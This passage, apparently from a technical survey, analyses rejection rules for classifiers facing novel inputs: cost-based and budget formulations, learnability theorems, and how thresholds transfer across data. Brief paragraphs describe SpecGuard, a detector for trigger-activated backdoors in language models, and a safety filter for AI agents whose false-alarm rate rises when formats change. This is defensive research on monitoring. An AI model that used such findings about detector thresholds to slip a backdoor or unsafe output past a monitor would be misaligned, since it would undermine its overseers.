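The standard way to solve this is to attach a price λ, a Lagrange multiplier, to each rejection and adjust the price until the budget is met. With p and q again for the densities of familiar and novel inputs at x, accepting x adds (1 − c) · p · r + c · q to the total. Declining it adds λ · [(1 − π) · p + π · q], because the budget counts both kinds of input in the proportions of the stream. Dividing by p gives the rule. Decline x when

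(1 − c) · r + c · g > λ · [(1 − π) + π · g].

Moving the last term to the left gives

(1 − c) · r + (c − λπ) · g > λ(1 − π).

The share now appears in the cut-off and in the weight on g. The weight contains −λπ because declining a novel input uses up a review that could have caught an error on a familiar input. Apart from a common scaling factor, λ(1 − π) is what Narasimhan and colleagues call c_in in their main text, and c − λπ is c_out. Their appendix swaps the two names, which matters to anyone implementing the method from it.

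Suppose b is 25% and c is 0.5. The budget should go first to the groups where a rejection prevents the most harm, in the order D, C, B. At a share of 1%, it covers all of D and C and a random 62% of B. At a share of 30%, D contains 20.1% of the stream, and the rest of the budget covers 28% of C and none of B. The acceptance rate for novel inputs rises from 6.9% to 31.6%. If the operator kept the rule designed for 1% when the share was 30%, the reviewers would receive 45% of all inputs.

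To choose λ, Narasimhan and colleagues need to estimate the share of novel inputs, which they suggest doing from an unlabelled sample collected in deployment. The search takes little compute because they train the models only once, then try several values of λ and keep the best rule that stays within the budget.

An operator may not need to estimate π. In the example, the order D, C, B, A is right for every share below 65%, so the operator can keep that order and move the cut-off each day to where it would have rejected 25% of recent inputs. This gives the best rule for the budget. In general, the right order depends on π, so a fixed order would meet the budget but not always in the best way. Meeting the budget also doesn't protect users, because the cut-off has to loosen just when novel inputs become common.

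### A minimum familiar acceptance rate

In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues object to the budget and put the limit on familiar acceptance instead. The user chooses a minimum rate t and a weight α, and the best rule minimizes

(1 − α) × selective risk + α × novel acceptance rate

among rules that accept at least a fraction t of familiar inputs. This α is unrelated to the α of Xia and Bouganis.

When α is above 0, the best rule accepts exactly t. If a rule accepts more, the operator can decline a random part of the inputs it accepts. The error rate among accepted familiar inputs stays the same and novel acceptance falls, so the weighted sum improves. Selective risk is then the fraction of familiar inputs accepted and wrong, divided by t. Multiplying the whole sum by t/(1 − α) removes that division and leaves a weight of αt/(1 − α) on novel acceptance. The score for each input is therefore

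r + [αt/(1 − α)] · g,

and the rule declines the inputs with the highest scores. Held-out familiar inputs are enough to set the cut-off.

Franc and colleagues concede that both formulations are well defined and that the choice depends on the application, but they prefer theirs for two main reasons. First, their best rule doesn't depend on π, which often changes, whereas they consider the budget version "not applicable in a nonstationary setup". Second, they have an explicit formula for the weight on g, whereas finding it in the budget version requires an optimization that uses clean samples of novel inputs.

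The first objection is too strong, since an operator can hold total rejections steady by counting them. It does hold for the best rule, which changes with π under a budget. Which limit is better seems to depend on what the organization can't change. An agency with twelve reviewers has a budget, even though its total rejection rate depends on π. A company that has promised to process 90% of ordinary claims automatically has a minimum acceptance rate for familiar inputs, and has to find more reviewers when novel claims arrive.

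### The novel share implied by α

The formula for the score contains no π, but it does contain α, and someone has to choose α. The cost-based rule uses the score r + (e2 − e3) · π/(1 − π) · g. The two scores are the same when

(e2 − e3) · π/(1 − π) = αt/(1 − α).

Suppose α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, answering a novel input is as bad as an ordinary error, and declining one carries no penalty. The right side is then 0.9, so the odds π/(1 − π) are 0.9 and π is 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. An operator who picks α = 0.5 because it seems neutral therefore ranks inputs as if nearly half were novel.

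The next table does the same for the five values of α that Franc and colleagues tested, with t at 0.9 throughout.

| α | Implied π if a novel input costs 1 | Implied π if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 23.1% | 2.9% |
| 0.50 | 47.4% | 8.3% |
| 0.75 | 73.0% | 21.3% |
| 0.90 | 89.0% | 44.8% |

α weights a rate computed over all novel inputs, however few there are, although Franc and colleagues call it a relative cost. To turn the cost of one wrong answer into a value for α, the operator needs to know how many such answers to expect. If only 1% of inputs are novel, α = 0.5 makes sense when answering a novel input is as bad as making 89 ordinary errors.

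The best rule depends on α. In the four-group example with t at 0.9, the best rule for α = 0.5 declines D and a random 58% of C. It answers all of B, where 40% of familiar inputs get a wrong label. The best rule for α = 0.1 declines D and a random 47% of B, and answers all of C. Both rules accept 90% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, the α = 0.1 rule gives 552 wrong answers when the share of novel inputs is 1%, compared with 780 for the α = 0.5 rule. At a share of 30%, it gives 1,494, compared with about 1,210. The two rules give the same number of wrong answers at a share of 13.9%, so if every wrong answer is equally bad, choosing between these values of α means guessing whether the share is above or below 13.9%.

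Choosing the minimum rate t also implicitly sets a cost for declining a familiar input. With α = 0.5, the cut-off is group C's score, 0.05 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.3. In the cost-based rule, the cut-off is e1, the cost of declining a familiar input. So this operator is acting as though one unnecessary review were as bad as 2.3 wrong answers, which few people would say if asked directly.

The budget formulation also depends on the unknown share, both explicitly through π and through the meaning of its weight c. Narasimhan and colleagues set c to 0.75 in their main experiments, where half of the test inputs were novel. At that share, this weight makes answering a novel input three times as bad as an ordinary error. At a novel share of 1%, it would make it 297 times as bad.

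Even limits on both acceptance rates imply a weight on g. The rule that accepted at least 80% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones had to treat B and C as equally good candidates, which requires a weight of 0.16. With equal costs, that is the weight for a novel share of 13.9%. But someone might have reasons for such a limit that don't involve counting errors. For example, if an adversary can send as many novel inputs as they like, there is no stable π to estimate, and the fraction accepted may be the only sensible thing to limit.

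The choice of α also affects which method performs best in experiments. Franc and colleagues compared their linear score, with g estimated from unlabelled data, against SIRC, Xia and Bouganis's nonlinear combination of a confidence score and a novelty score. Both methods used the same estimates of r and g. The results are again averaged combined risks, so lower is better. At α = 0.5, the linear score had the lower risk on all five sets of novel images, by 3 to 8 points. At α = 0.1, the two methods tied at 8.4 on the set whose classes most resemble ImageNet's, SIRC was slightly better on another difficult set (8.1 against 8.3), and the linear score was better by less than a point on the other three.

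The paper's description of the linear score as consistently better across values of α is nearly true, but the advantage almost disappears at α = 0.1, which implies a novel share of at most 10% when costs are equal. With equal costs and t at 0.9, an operator who expects between 1% and 20% of inputs to be novel would want α between 0.01 and 0.22, whereas the main experiments used 0.5.

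## Why the kind of novel input matters as well as the share

Every combined rule so far uses the likelihood ratio g, whose numerator is the density of novel inputs. Two streams with the same share of novel inputs can therefore have different best rules if their novel inputs are distributed differently.

Researchers call novel inputs near when they resemble the known classes and far when they don't. In an injury survey, a new infection that employers describe in the same words as an old one would be near, and an invoice uploaded by mistake would be far. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual test cases. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, handwritten digits are far, and photographs from the related CIFAR-100 collection are near.

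Whether novel inputs count as near, mid or far depends on the classifier's training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) sorted novel image collections into these three groups using distances between collections, measured with CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable vectors. House numbers were mid for the CIFAR classifiers and far for a classifier trained on TinyImageNet.

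### The same share with different novel inputs

In the four-group example, 60% of novel inputs fall in group D, which has only 3% of the familiar ones, so most novel inputs are far from the familiar ones. For a version where most are near, let the novel frequencies be 0.40, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10. The familiar frequencies, the conditional risks and the costs (e1 = 0.25, e2 = 1, e3 = 0) stay the same.

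| Group | g, far version | g, near version | Decline when π exceeds (far) | Decline when π exceeds (near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 0.57 | 76.3% | 28.7% |
| B | 0.33 | 0.67 | always | always |
| C | 2.5 | 3.3 | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| D | 20 | 3.3 | 0.25% | 1.5% |

In the near version, A and C become worth declining at lower shares than in the far version, but D only at a higher one, because falling in D is much weaker evidence of novelty. So an operator who expects near novelty can't just make the rule stricter everywhere. At a share of 1%, the rule with the lowest average loss declines B and D in the far version but only B in the near version. At 40%, the best rule in the far version still answers A, with an average loss of 0.073 per input. In the near version, that rule's average loss is 0.213, compared with 0.150 for declining everything.

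The rule "decline B and D" accepts 35% of novel inputs in the far version and 80% in the near one. At a share of 20%, its cost rises from 0.122 in the far version to 0.212 in the near one. Switching to the lowest-cost rule at that share, which declines B, C and D in both versions, removes only part of this increase. That rule costs 0.081 in the far version and 0.151 in the near one. Knowing π exactly doesn't help with the rest, because near novel inputs are mixed in with the familiar inputs of group A, which the classifier nearly always answers correctly.

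Targets that don't depend on π have the same problem. The limits used earlier, accepting at least 80% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones, could both be met in the far version. In the near version, accepting group A alone lets in 40% of novel inputs, and accepting 80% of familiar inputs lets in at least 46.7%, so no rule can meet both limits, whatever the share of novel inputs.

If a stream contains both kinds, each kind needs its own share. Writing π for the total, the rule becomes: decline x when

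r(x) + (e2 − e3) · [π_near · g_near(x) + π_far · g_far(x)] / (1 − π) > e1.

For example, when novel inputs make up 1% of all inputs, D is worth declining only if more than about a tenth of the novel inputs are of the far kind.

### Inputs that look new but belong to a known class

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) sort a deployed classifier's errors into three types: type A on familiar inputs, type B on novel inputs, and type C on covariate-shifted inputs. They write that research on rejection had neglected type C because people working on covariate shift mostly tried to make classifiers more robust and did not ask which answers to withhold.

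They conclude that novelty detection is the wrong target for someone who wants reliable answers. Even a perfect detector accepts familiar inputs that the classifier mislabels, and an imperfect one also rejects familiar inputs that the classifier would label correctly. The same objection applies more strongly to a detector that flags covariate-shifted inputs, and the cost calculation shows when flagging them is a mistake.

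Let σ be the share of covariate-shifted inputs, s(x) their density, and u(x) the classifier's error rate on them. Their true class is on the list, so answering one costs u(x) on average and declining it costs e1, as for a familiar input. With p and q again for the familiar and novel densities, declining x is cheaper when

(1 − π − σ) · p · (r − e1) + σ · s · (u − e1) + π · q · (e2 − e3) > 0.

The novel term is never negative, so novel inputs always count in favour of declining. The covariate-shifted term does so only when u exceeds e1. When u is below e1, a larger σ counts in favour of answering.

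Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 inputs come from outside the training distribution, and that they are divided among the four groups in the same proportions as in the far version. How to handle them depends on what kind of inputs they are.

| The 2,000 inputs | Cheapest rule declines | Cost per input | Cost of declining B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| novel | B, C and D | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| covariate-shifted, 10% error rate | B | 0.072 | 0.120 |
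| covariate-shifted, 40% error rate | B and D | 0.113 | 0.123 |

A monitor's report that 20% of inputs look unlike the training data is therefore not enough to set a threshold. In the second row, an operator who treats the 2,000 inputs as novel sends 1,900 of them to reviewers, although the classifier would have classified nine in ten correctly.

The 40% error rate in the third row is above e1, yet the best rule still answers group C. This is because the rejector can't separate the 600 covariate-shifted inputs in C from the 960 familiar ones, and the error rate over both together is 18.5%. If it could separate them, it should decline the 600. The rule "decline covariate-shifted inputs when their error rate exceeds e1" holds for inputs that the rejector can tell apart from the rest.

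*Know When to Abstain* uses two densities instead of the separate components, one for inputs the classifier gets right and one for inputs it gets wrong, regardless of where the inputs came from. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about deciding between two hypotheses, then implies that for any given rate of declining correct answers, no score accepts fewer wrong answers than the ratio of these densities.

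This states the goal neatly, but the two densities still depend on the composition of the stream. In the far version, when 1% of inputs are novel, an answer is wrong with probability 40% in group B and 33% in group D, so B should be rejected first. When 20% are novel, the probabilities are 45% and 87%, so D should be rejected first. A different mix of covariate-shifted inputs would change the order in the same way.

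The paper's practical scores also need the two densities, which they estimate from training data. One score compares an input's distance to the nearest correctly classified training examples with its distance to the nearest misclassified ones. This should work on covariate-shifted inputs to the extent that the classifier's mistakes on them resemble its mistakes in training. Such a resemblance seems plausible for paintings of cats shown to a classifier trained on photographs, but a novel input need not resemble any earlier mistake.

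### Why familiar data can't settle the question

Franc and colleagues proved that familiar data alone can't yield a near-optimal combined rejector, by the standard of "probably approximately correct" learning. A learner meets this standard if, for any chosen margin, some finite number of familiar examples brings it within that margin of the best rejector with high probability. The same number must be enough for every familiar distribution, every novel distribution and every share. No learner meets the standard unless it has only one candidate selector.

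Two cases with different distributions of novel inputs illustrate this. Both use the familiar inputs of the four-group example, require a familiar acceptance rate of at least 85%, and weight selective risk and novel acceptance equally (α = 0.5). In the first case, all novel inputs fall in group B. The best rejector declines all of B and nothing else, so it accepts no novel inputs, and its weighted sum is 0.015. In the second case, all novel inputs fall in group C. The best rejector declines all of C and a fifth of B, and its weighted sum is 0.040.

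The familiar data look the same in both cases, so the learner has no basis for behaving differently. It can't decline all of both groups, because B and C together hold 27% of familiar inputs and the limit is 15%. The best compromise declines 56% of each group and accepts 44% of novel inputs. Any other rejector within the limit accepts more than 44% in one of the two cases. The weighted sum for any rejector within the limit is therefore at least 0.22 in at least one case. A million additional familiar examples would improve the estimates of r but would not show which case the learner is in.

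Franc and colleagues' own proof is less direct. They construct a cost-based problem with the same best rejector as their target, using α as the novel share and choosing the costs to make the two match. They then show that a rejector close to the best for their target would also be close to the best for the cost-based problem. A learner for their target would therefore also be a learner for the cost-based problem, and the 2022 conference version of Fang and colleagues' work had already shown that no learner for that problem exists.

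Fang and colleagues base their argument on a condition that any learnable problem has to satisfy. For every share of novel inputs, the lowest achievable error on the mixture must equal the weighted average of the lowest error on familiar inputs and the lowest error on novel inputs. This condition is necessary because a learner that sees only familiar data has no information about the share. A single rejector therefore has to do well at every share, which requires it to be nearly the best on both familiar and novel inputs at once.

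The condition fails when the two distributions overlap. Suppose only mistakes in telling familiar inputs from novel ones count, not mistakes in class labels. Accepting everything gives no errors on familiar inputs, and declining everything gives none on novel inputs, so the weighted average of the two error rates is zero. But in the far version, when 20% of inputs are novel, even the best rule gets 10.4% of inputs wrong, mostly because group C contains both familiar and novel inputs.

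Even a learner that knew both distributions exactly would fail here, because it doesn't know the share. In the two-case example, by contrast, the share played no part, and the obstacle was that the learner didn't know the kind of novelty. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, define learning with the share given in advance and point out that some problems with overlapping distributions then become learnable.

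### Assumptions that get around the theorem

The theorem applies to learners that must handle every possible distribution of novel inputs, but a real operator may be willing to rule some out. The most obvious way is to assume that familiar and novel inputs never occupy the same region. Then g is zero on every familiar input and infinite on every novel one. The best rule is then to decline everything in the novel region and apply Chow's rule to the rest, and it is the same for every share π above zero.

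The learner still has to find the boundary from familiar data, and Garov and Chaudhuri prove that separation alone isn't enough for this. Their proof uses problems that a rejector could solve perfectly by accepting every point on a line segment except one. The learner doesn't know which point to reject, and it could be any point missing from its sample. The set of candidate rejectors is so simple that ordinary classification with it would be easy, so the result disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Across all problems with separated regions, no learner can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π). With a novel share of 20%, this is 16%, not much better than the 20% error from accepting everything.

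If every novel input lies further than some known distance τ from every familiar one, the learner can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It then never accepts a novel input, and it accepts nearly all familiar ones once the sample is large enough. But no fixed number of examples is enough for every familiar distribution, unless the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size. Garov and Chaudhuri call the weaker guarantee, where the number needed depends on the distribution, non-uniform learnability. They suggest that it may help explain why detectors work in practice despite the negative theorems.

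A smoothness assumption can replace the assumption of a gap between familiar and novel inputs. If the novel density can't change too abruptly, only a few novel inputs can lie very close to the familiar region, so accepting a small enough ball around each training example is nearly safe. If the familiar density is smooth, the learner can accept inputs where that density is high. Assuming that the familiar region is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points, is less useful than it sounds, because when nearly all familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the smallest convex shape containing any finite sample covers almost none of them.

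These positive results concern telling familiar inputs from novel ones, and the learner has to know τ or the degree of smoothness beforehand. They also exclude the hardest kind of near novelty, where a novel input can look exactly like a familiar one. To handle that case, the operator needs information about the novel inputs. Franc and colleagues use an unlabelled deployment sample, which requires a different assumption, irreducibility, about what the novel distribution may contain.

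Results in their appendix suggest that near novelty remains much harder to handle even then. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, they learned g from an unlabelled mixture and added it to r. When the novel inputs were handwritten digits, the combined risk averaged over acceptance rates fell from 15.1 for confidence alone to 3.1. When they were CIFAR-10 photographs, which are nearer to the familiar data, it fell only from 13.9 to 13.1. Estimating g from clean novel samples, which an operator would not have, lowered the CIFAR-10 risk to 7.6. So having to estimate g from a mixture explains some of the difficulty with CIFAR-10, but not all of it.

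### Preparing for one kind and meeting another

An operator might collect some novel inputs in advance and train on them. In 2023, Narasimhan and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. They compared a rejector trained with an unlabelled mixture of familiar and novel images against "black-box" rejectors, which combine existing scores and use only familiar data. They measured the joint risk averaged over rejection rates, where lower is better.

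When the novel training images came from the same collection as the novel test images, the rejector trained on them had the lowest risk of all methods on five of seven collections. On textures its risk was 0.218, compared with 0.318 for the better black-box rejector. When the novel training images came from a general set of random photographs, that black-box rejector did better on four of five collections. On house numbers its risk was 0.223, compared with 0.289 for the rejector trained on novel images. Narasimhan and colleagues think the mismatch between the novel training and test images led to poor estimates of the density ratio.

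The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the share of novel images in the training mixture changed along with their kind, from 10% in the first experiment to 90% in the second. The scores also vary a good deal for other reasons. Plain confidence does not use the novel training images, yet its score on one collection was 0.392 in one set of runs and 0.291 in another. Comparing methods within one set of runs is therefore safer than comparing one method across sets.

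In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the classifier. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest class centre in the network's internal features, adjusted for how those features vary. The probability that this score ranked an image from a trained class as more familiar than a dog was 0.537, barely better than chance. Telling the three trained classes apart did not require features that separate dogs from cats, so dogs and cats overlapped in the network's internal features.

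Li and colleagues also tested whether an operator could select the useful features. On classifiers trained on ImageNet, keeping only the directions that best exposed a given novel collection improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions selected to expose one set of unseen ImageNet-like classes made the detector worse on textures and on pictures of plants and animals. They conclude that detecting novelty with a classifier trained only on known classes is misconceived. That seems too sweeping, given how well such detectors do on some far sets, but their results fit the theorem in showing that the best way to measure novelty depends on the novel inputs.

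Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied this dependence across many scores, four familiar datasets and two types of network. Simple scores based on the class probabilities were consistently best at catching misclassified familiar images. For novel images, the best score depended on the type of network as well as how distant the novelty was. On convolutional networks, an older design for images, margin-based scores (roughly, how clearly the top class leads) did best on near novelty, and scores based on an input's position among the training features became more competitive as novelty grew more distant. On vision transformers, a newer design, most of the leading scores measured how badly a reduced set of features reconstructs the input.

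They then tried to choose a score without any novel data. Their predictor uses eight measurements of how tightly a trained classifier clusters its classes to produce a shortlist of scores. They trained it on one convolutional network and tested it on another, where it cut the average shortfall from the best available score by 55 to 80% compared with always using the strongest single score. But they measured the shortfall with the best member of each shortlist, which an operator without novel data can't identify. The shortlist is also the same for near, mid and far novelty, so it doesn't indicate which kind to expect, and the threshold on the chosen score still depends on the kind.

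## What happens when a threshold is carried over to new data

Many operators choose a threshold on one dataset and use it on data from another source. The threshold can fail on the new data because familiar inputs get different scores, because the novel inputs are of a different kind, or because the share of novel inputs has changed.

The table shows each change separately in the four-group example, for the rule that declines groups B and D. The novel share starts at 10%. In the second row, a tenth of all familiar inputs have unusual wording, which moves them from group A to group D. In the third row, the novel inputs switch from the far version to the near one.

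| What changes | Familiar acceptance | Novel acceptance | Rejected, of all inputs | Novel, of the rejected | Novel, of the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 82% | 35% | 22.7% | 29% | 4.5% |
| familiar inputs drift | 72% | 35% | 31.7% | 21% | 5.1% |
| novel inputs become near | 82% | 80% | 18.2% | 11% | 9.8% |
| novel share rises to 30% | 82% | 35% | 32.1% | 61% | 15.5% |

Drift in the familiar inputs raises the false alarm rate, the fraction of familiar inputs that the rule rejects, from 18% to 28%. A new kind of novelty changes the novel acceptance rate. A rise in π, the share of novel inputs, changes neither acceptance rate but adds to the reviewers' work and lowers the purity of the accepted inputs.

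### Telling the causes apart

An operator who only counts rejections can't distinguish drift from a rise in π, since both raise the rejection rate to about 32%. But reviewers open every rejected input, so they can count how many are novel. The novel share of rejected inputs falls to 21% under drift and rises to 61% when π rises.

Near novelty is harder to notice because rejections become less frequent. The rejection rate and the proportion of rejected inputs that are novel are almost what they would be if the novel share had fallen to 3.3%, in which case 19.6% of inputs would be rejected and 11% of those would be novel. A fall in the share would be an improvement, but the switch to near novelty more than doubles the number of novel inputs that get an answer. Someone has to check a sample of accepted inputs to tell which has happened.

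The check requires knowing only whether each input is familiar or novel, not its correct class. In a random sample of 500 inputs from a stream with 10% novel inputs, about 50 would be novel. The standard error of the novel acceptance rate would then be about 7 percentage points, small enough to tell 35% from 80%. If only 1% of inputs were novel, the sample would contain about five novel inputs, too few to measure the rate usefully.

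Without labels, some changes are impossible to tell apart. For example, when 30% of inputs are novel, groups A to D hold 50.5%, 12%, 17.4% and 20.1% of the stream. A stream with no novel inputs would look the same if its familiar inputs had drifted to exactly those proportions. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) proves this as a theorem and calculates how much it reduces detection.

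Suppose a rule may flag at most 10% of familiar inputs, even after drift, and the novel inputs look exactly like the most unusual tenth of the familiar ones. If 5% of the stream is novel, the unusual region holds 14.5% of it, made up of the novel inputs and a tenth of the other 95%. But the whole stream could also be familiar inputs that have drifted, so the rule may flag only 10% of it. Since it can't distinguish between inputs inside the region, it catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the novel ones. With a false alarm limit of a, the general formula is

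a / [π + a · (1 − π)].

When 30% of inputs are novel, the ceiling is 27%. This is a worst case, and a rule can do better when novel inputs look different from unusual familiar ones. Operators who rely on unlabelled data have to assume some difference of this kind.

### Accepting 95% of familiar inputs

Researchers often set a novelty threshold by scoring held-out familiar inputs and choosing the value that accepts 95% of them. They then report the fraction of novel inputs accepted at that threshold, usually called FPR95. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, treats anomalies as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the fraction of normal inputs flagged at the threshold that flags 95% of anomalies.

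The 95% figure is a convention and isn't calculated from how harmful each kind of error is. In the four-group example, a rule that ranks inputs by likelihood ratio accepts 95% of familiar inputs when it rejects all of group D and a sixth of group C. If 1% of inputs are novel, this rule rejects 495 familiar inputs and 65 novel ones out of 10,000 in the far version. It accepts 35% of novel inputs in the far version and 83% in the near version, although it accepts 95% of familiar inputs in both.

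Benchmarks usually don't test whether such a threshold transfers. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* that benchmarks conventionally set the threshold on the familiar test images themselves. This guarantees that 95% of those images are accepted. An operator who sets the threshold before deployment can't be sure of that rate, so a published FPR95 may describe a threshold the operator would not have chosen.

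### Good ranking with a bad threshold

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. It depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the results of applying a fixed threshold also depend on their values.

For example, suppose higher scores mean greater novelty, and the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar inputs and 3 for novel ones. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of familiar inputs and accepts 8.8% of novel ones. If a new camera adds 1 to every score, the same threshold flags 26% of familiar inputs. If the camera subtracts 1 instead, the threshold flags 0.4% of familiar inputs but accepts 36% of novel ones. The AUROC is 98.3% in all three cases.

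*SpecGuard* (2026) describes the same problem in a detector for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off in a language model. The detector's scores on ordinary prompts differed between conversation, arithmetic, programming and summarization. In all four domains, prompts with the trigger still scored far below ordinary prompts on average, and the AUROC was still 0.874 on summarization, the hardest domain. The detector could therefore stay the same, but its threshold had to be set on prompts like those in deployment.

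AUROC can still be a reasonable guide to which detector to use. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the detector with the highest AUROC also had the fewest false alarms at a fixed detection rate for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. The operator then has to find its threshold separately.

### How much familiar scores drift

Balachandran measured the drift in 96 settings, using networks that process photographs, text and documents. A threshold set on training data to flag 10% of familiar inputs flagged 19.4% of the familiar test inputs on average. The rate was 1.3 to 2.2 times the target across the four families of networks. A threshold set on held-out familiar inputs from the test data flagged 10.0%.

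The spread of the networks' internal features had changed, so correcting only their averages did not help. Correcting both the average and the spread with the true values removed about 75% of the excess, while estimating the correction from the stream removed only about 38%. Some of this drift may occur because networks respond differently to examples they were trained on. Setting the threshold on held-out data would then remove that part, but it would not help when the stream changes later.

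A change in format can do more damage. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a filter that compares texts to keep AI agents safe. The chosen threshold gave no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. With new request templates and source formats, the filter flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). If the new replies had come from the same distribution as the old ones, a false alarm rate above about 1.6% would have been unlikely. The templates and formats changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the false alarms.

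### How much novel acceptance varies

De la Jara and colleagues report that between 93.7% and 99.3% of supposedly novel images pass a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images. These figures don't show a transfer failure, though they may look like it, because they come from a check on the benchmark and use a score that is not one of the seven detectors in the main study.

For this check, they split ImageNet's validation images into a gallery of 25,000 and a second set of 25,000. They used CLIP to measure how similar each image in the second set was to its nearest neighbour in the gallery, and set the threshold to accept 95% of the second set. They then applied the threshold to 5,000 images each from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, four collections that researchers have long used as novel inputs.

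Similarity to the nearest neighbour was practically useless for this task, since a score that contained no information would also accept about 95% of all images. Proper detectors did much better on the same four collections. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, MCM accepted 42.7% of the novel ones and NegLabel accepted 26.0%. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that the old benchmark is not visually clean. One of its Places photographs is a copy of an ImageNet validation image.

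Their main study is more relevant to moving a detector to a new task. They ran the seven detectors on 17 familiar datasets and reset the threshold each time to accept 95% of familiar images. The next table gives the percentage of novel images that four of the detectors accepted. MaxLogit measures how strongly an image matches its closest class name, and MCM measures how strong that match is relative to the other class names. NegLabel also compares the image with thousands of words for things outside those classes.

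| Familiar images | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis distance | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 75 | 61 | 96 | 47 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 2 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 61 | 98 | 0 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65 | 83 | 39 | 89 |
| Infographics | 100 | 87 | 81 | 49 |

Each of the seven detectors accepted more than 80% of novel images for at least one familiar dataset. An operator who recalibrates perfectly on a new set of familiar images therefore keeps familiar acceptance at 95% but may accept almost none or almost all of the novel inputs. Some of the high figures may overstate the problem, because De la Jara and colleagues did not remove every "novel" image whose subject matched a known class. These images can't explain the difference between 0% and 98% on satellite images, since both detectors were tested on the same images.

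They also tried to make the choice of detector matter less. Their guard takes a detector's score and two measures of how well the image matches the class names, converts each to a percentile among familiar images, and uses the lowest of the three. In their main five-dataset test, this lowered the share of novel images that MCM accepted from 42.6% to 30.5%. Among five detectors that use only class names, the gap between the best and worst shrank from 29.9 percentage points to 3.3. They developed the guard on smaller versions of the same five tasks, so these gains may be somewhat inflated.

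Sometimes a detector ranks familiar and novel inputs poorly on new data, and moving the threshold can't fix that. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) tested CLIP-based detectors on images of colorectal tissue, treating some tissue types as familiar and others as novel. One detector, MCM, had an AUROC of 97.7% when separating ordinary photographs from iNaturalist images, but only 31.2% on tissue. An AUROC below 50% means the detector tends to give familiar tissue higher novelty scores than novel tissue. On tissue from other scanners and sites, MCM reached 37.2%, while Mahalanobis distance reached 70.8%.

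Wisell and Sekeh measured AUROC, not the effect of carrying a threshold from one hospital to another. Still, their results suggest that a small labelled sample can reveal the worst failures. With 50 labelled tissue images, their method identified all four detectors that ranked the inputs backwards and gave those detectors no weight.

### A case where thresholds held up

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) found in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that thresholds transferred reasonably well in a different task. They had language models replace doubtful claims with vaguer ones, such as the year of someone's birth instead of the exact date. The model states its confidence in each claim, and a threshold on that confidence determines which claims become vaguer.

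Thresholds chosen on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 subjects, were applied to FactScore, which asks for biographies. Averaged over five models, the error rates stayed "broadly aligned" with the targets, especially when the targets were strict, though they matched less closely than on LongFact. The biographies were also harder, as the same method made more errors on them, so the result doesn't depend on the two datasets being equally difficult.

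This is evidence that thresholds can transfer, but it covers only factual errors, not novel inputs. A model can make a doubtful claim vaguer until it is true, or drop it, but a classifier has no correct class to assign to a novel input. An average over five models can also be close to the target when some models are above it and others are below.

### A different share can change which method is better

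The share of novel inputs can also change which method does best. Xia and Bouganis found this when they varied the mix of test images, and Narasimhan and colleagues found another example in their CIFAR-100 experiments, which used pictures of house numbers as the novel images. Those experiments compared plain softmax confidence with a "coupled" classifier, which has an extra output for rejection and also trains on a mixture of familiar and random photographs. The scores below are again averaged joint risks, so lower is better.

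| Novel share of test images | Plain confidence | Coupled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.171 | 0.175 |
| 50% | 0.318 | 0.287 |
| 75% | 0.501 | 0.460 |

The gap at 25% is too small to mean much by itself. At 50%, the 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.02 on either side of each score. But the same reversal occurred when the novel images were photographs of places. Plain confidence went from slightly better (0.186 against 0.191) to clearly worse (0.518 against 0.487).

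A likely reason is that the coupled classifier is better at recognizing novel images, which matters more as those images become more common. The reversal doesn't affect every comparison. On house numbers, one of Narasimhan and colleagues' plug-in rejectors had the lowest risk at all three shares. An operator choosing between two methods with different strengths still needs some idea of π, even if each method has a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

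### Refitting the threshold on each batch

One response to all this is to stop carrying thresholds over and choose a new one for each batch of unlabelled inputs. Otsu's method, which dates from the 1970s, does this for any list of scores. It tries every cut and keeps the one that maximizes

w0 · w1 · (m0 − m1)²,

where w0 and w1 are the fractions of inputs on each side of the cut and m0 and m1 are their average scores. If a batch contains two large, well-separated groups, the best cut falls between them.

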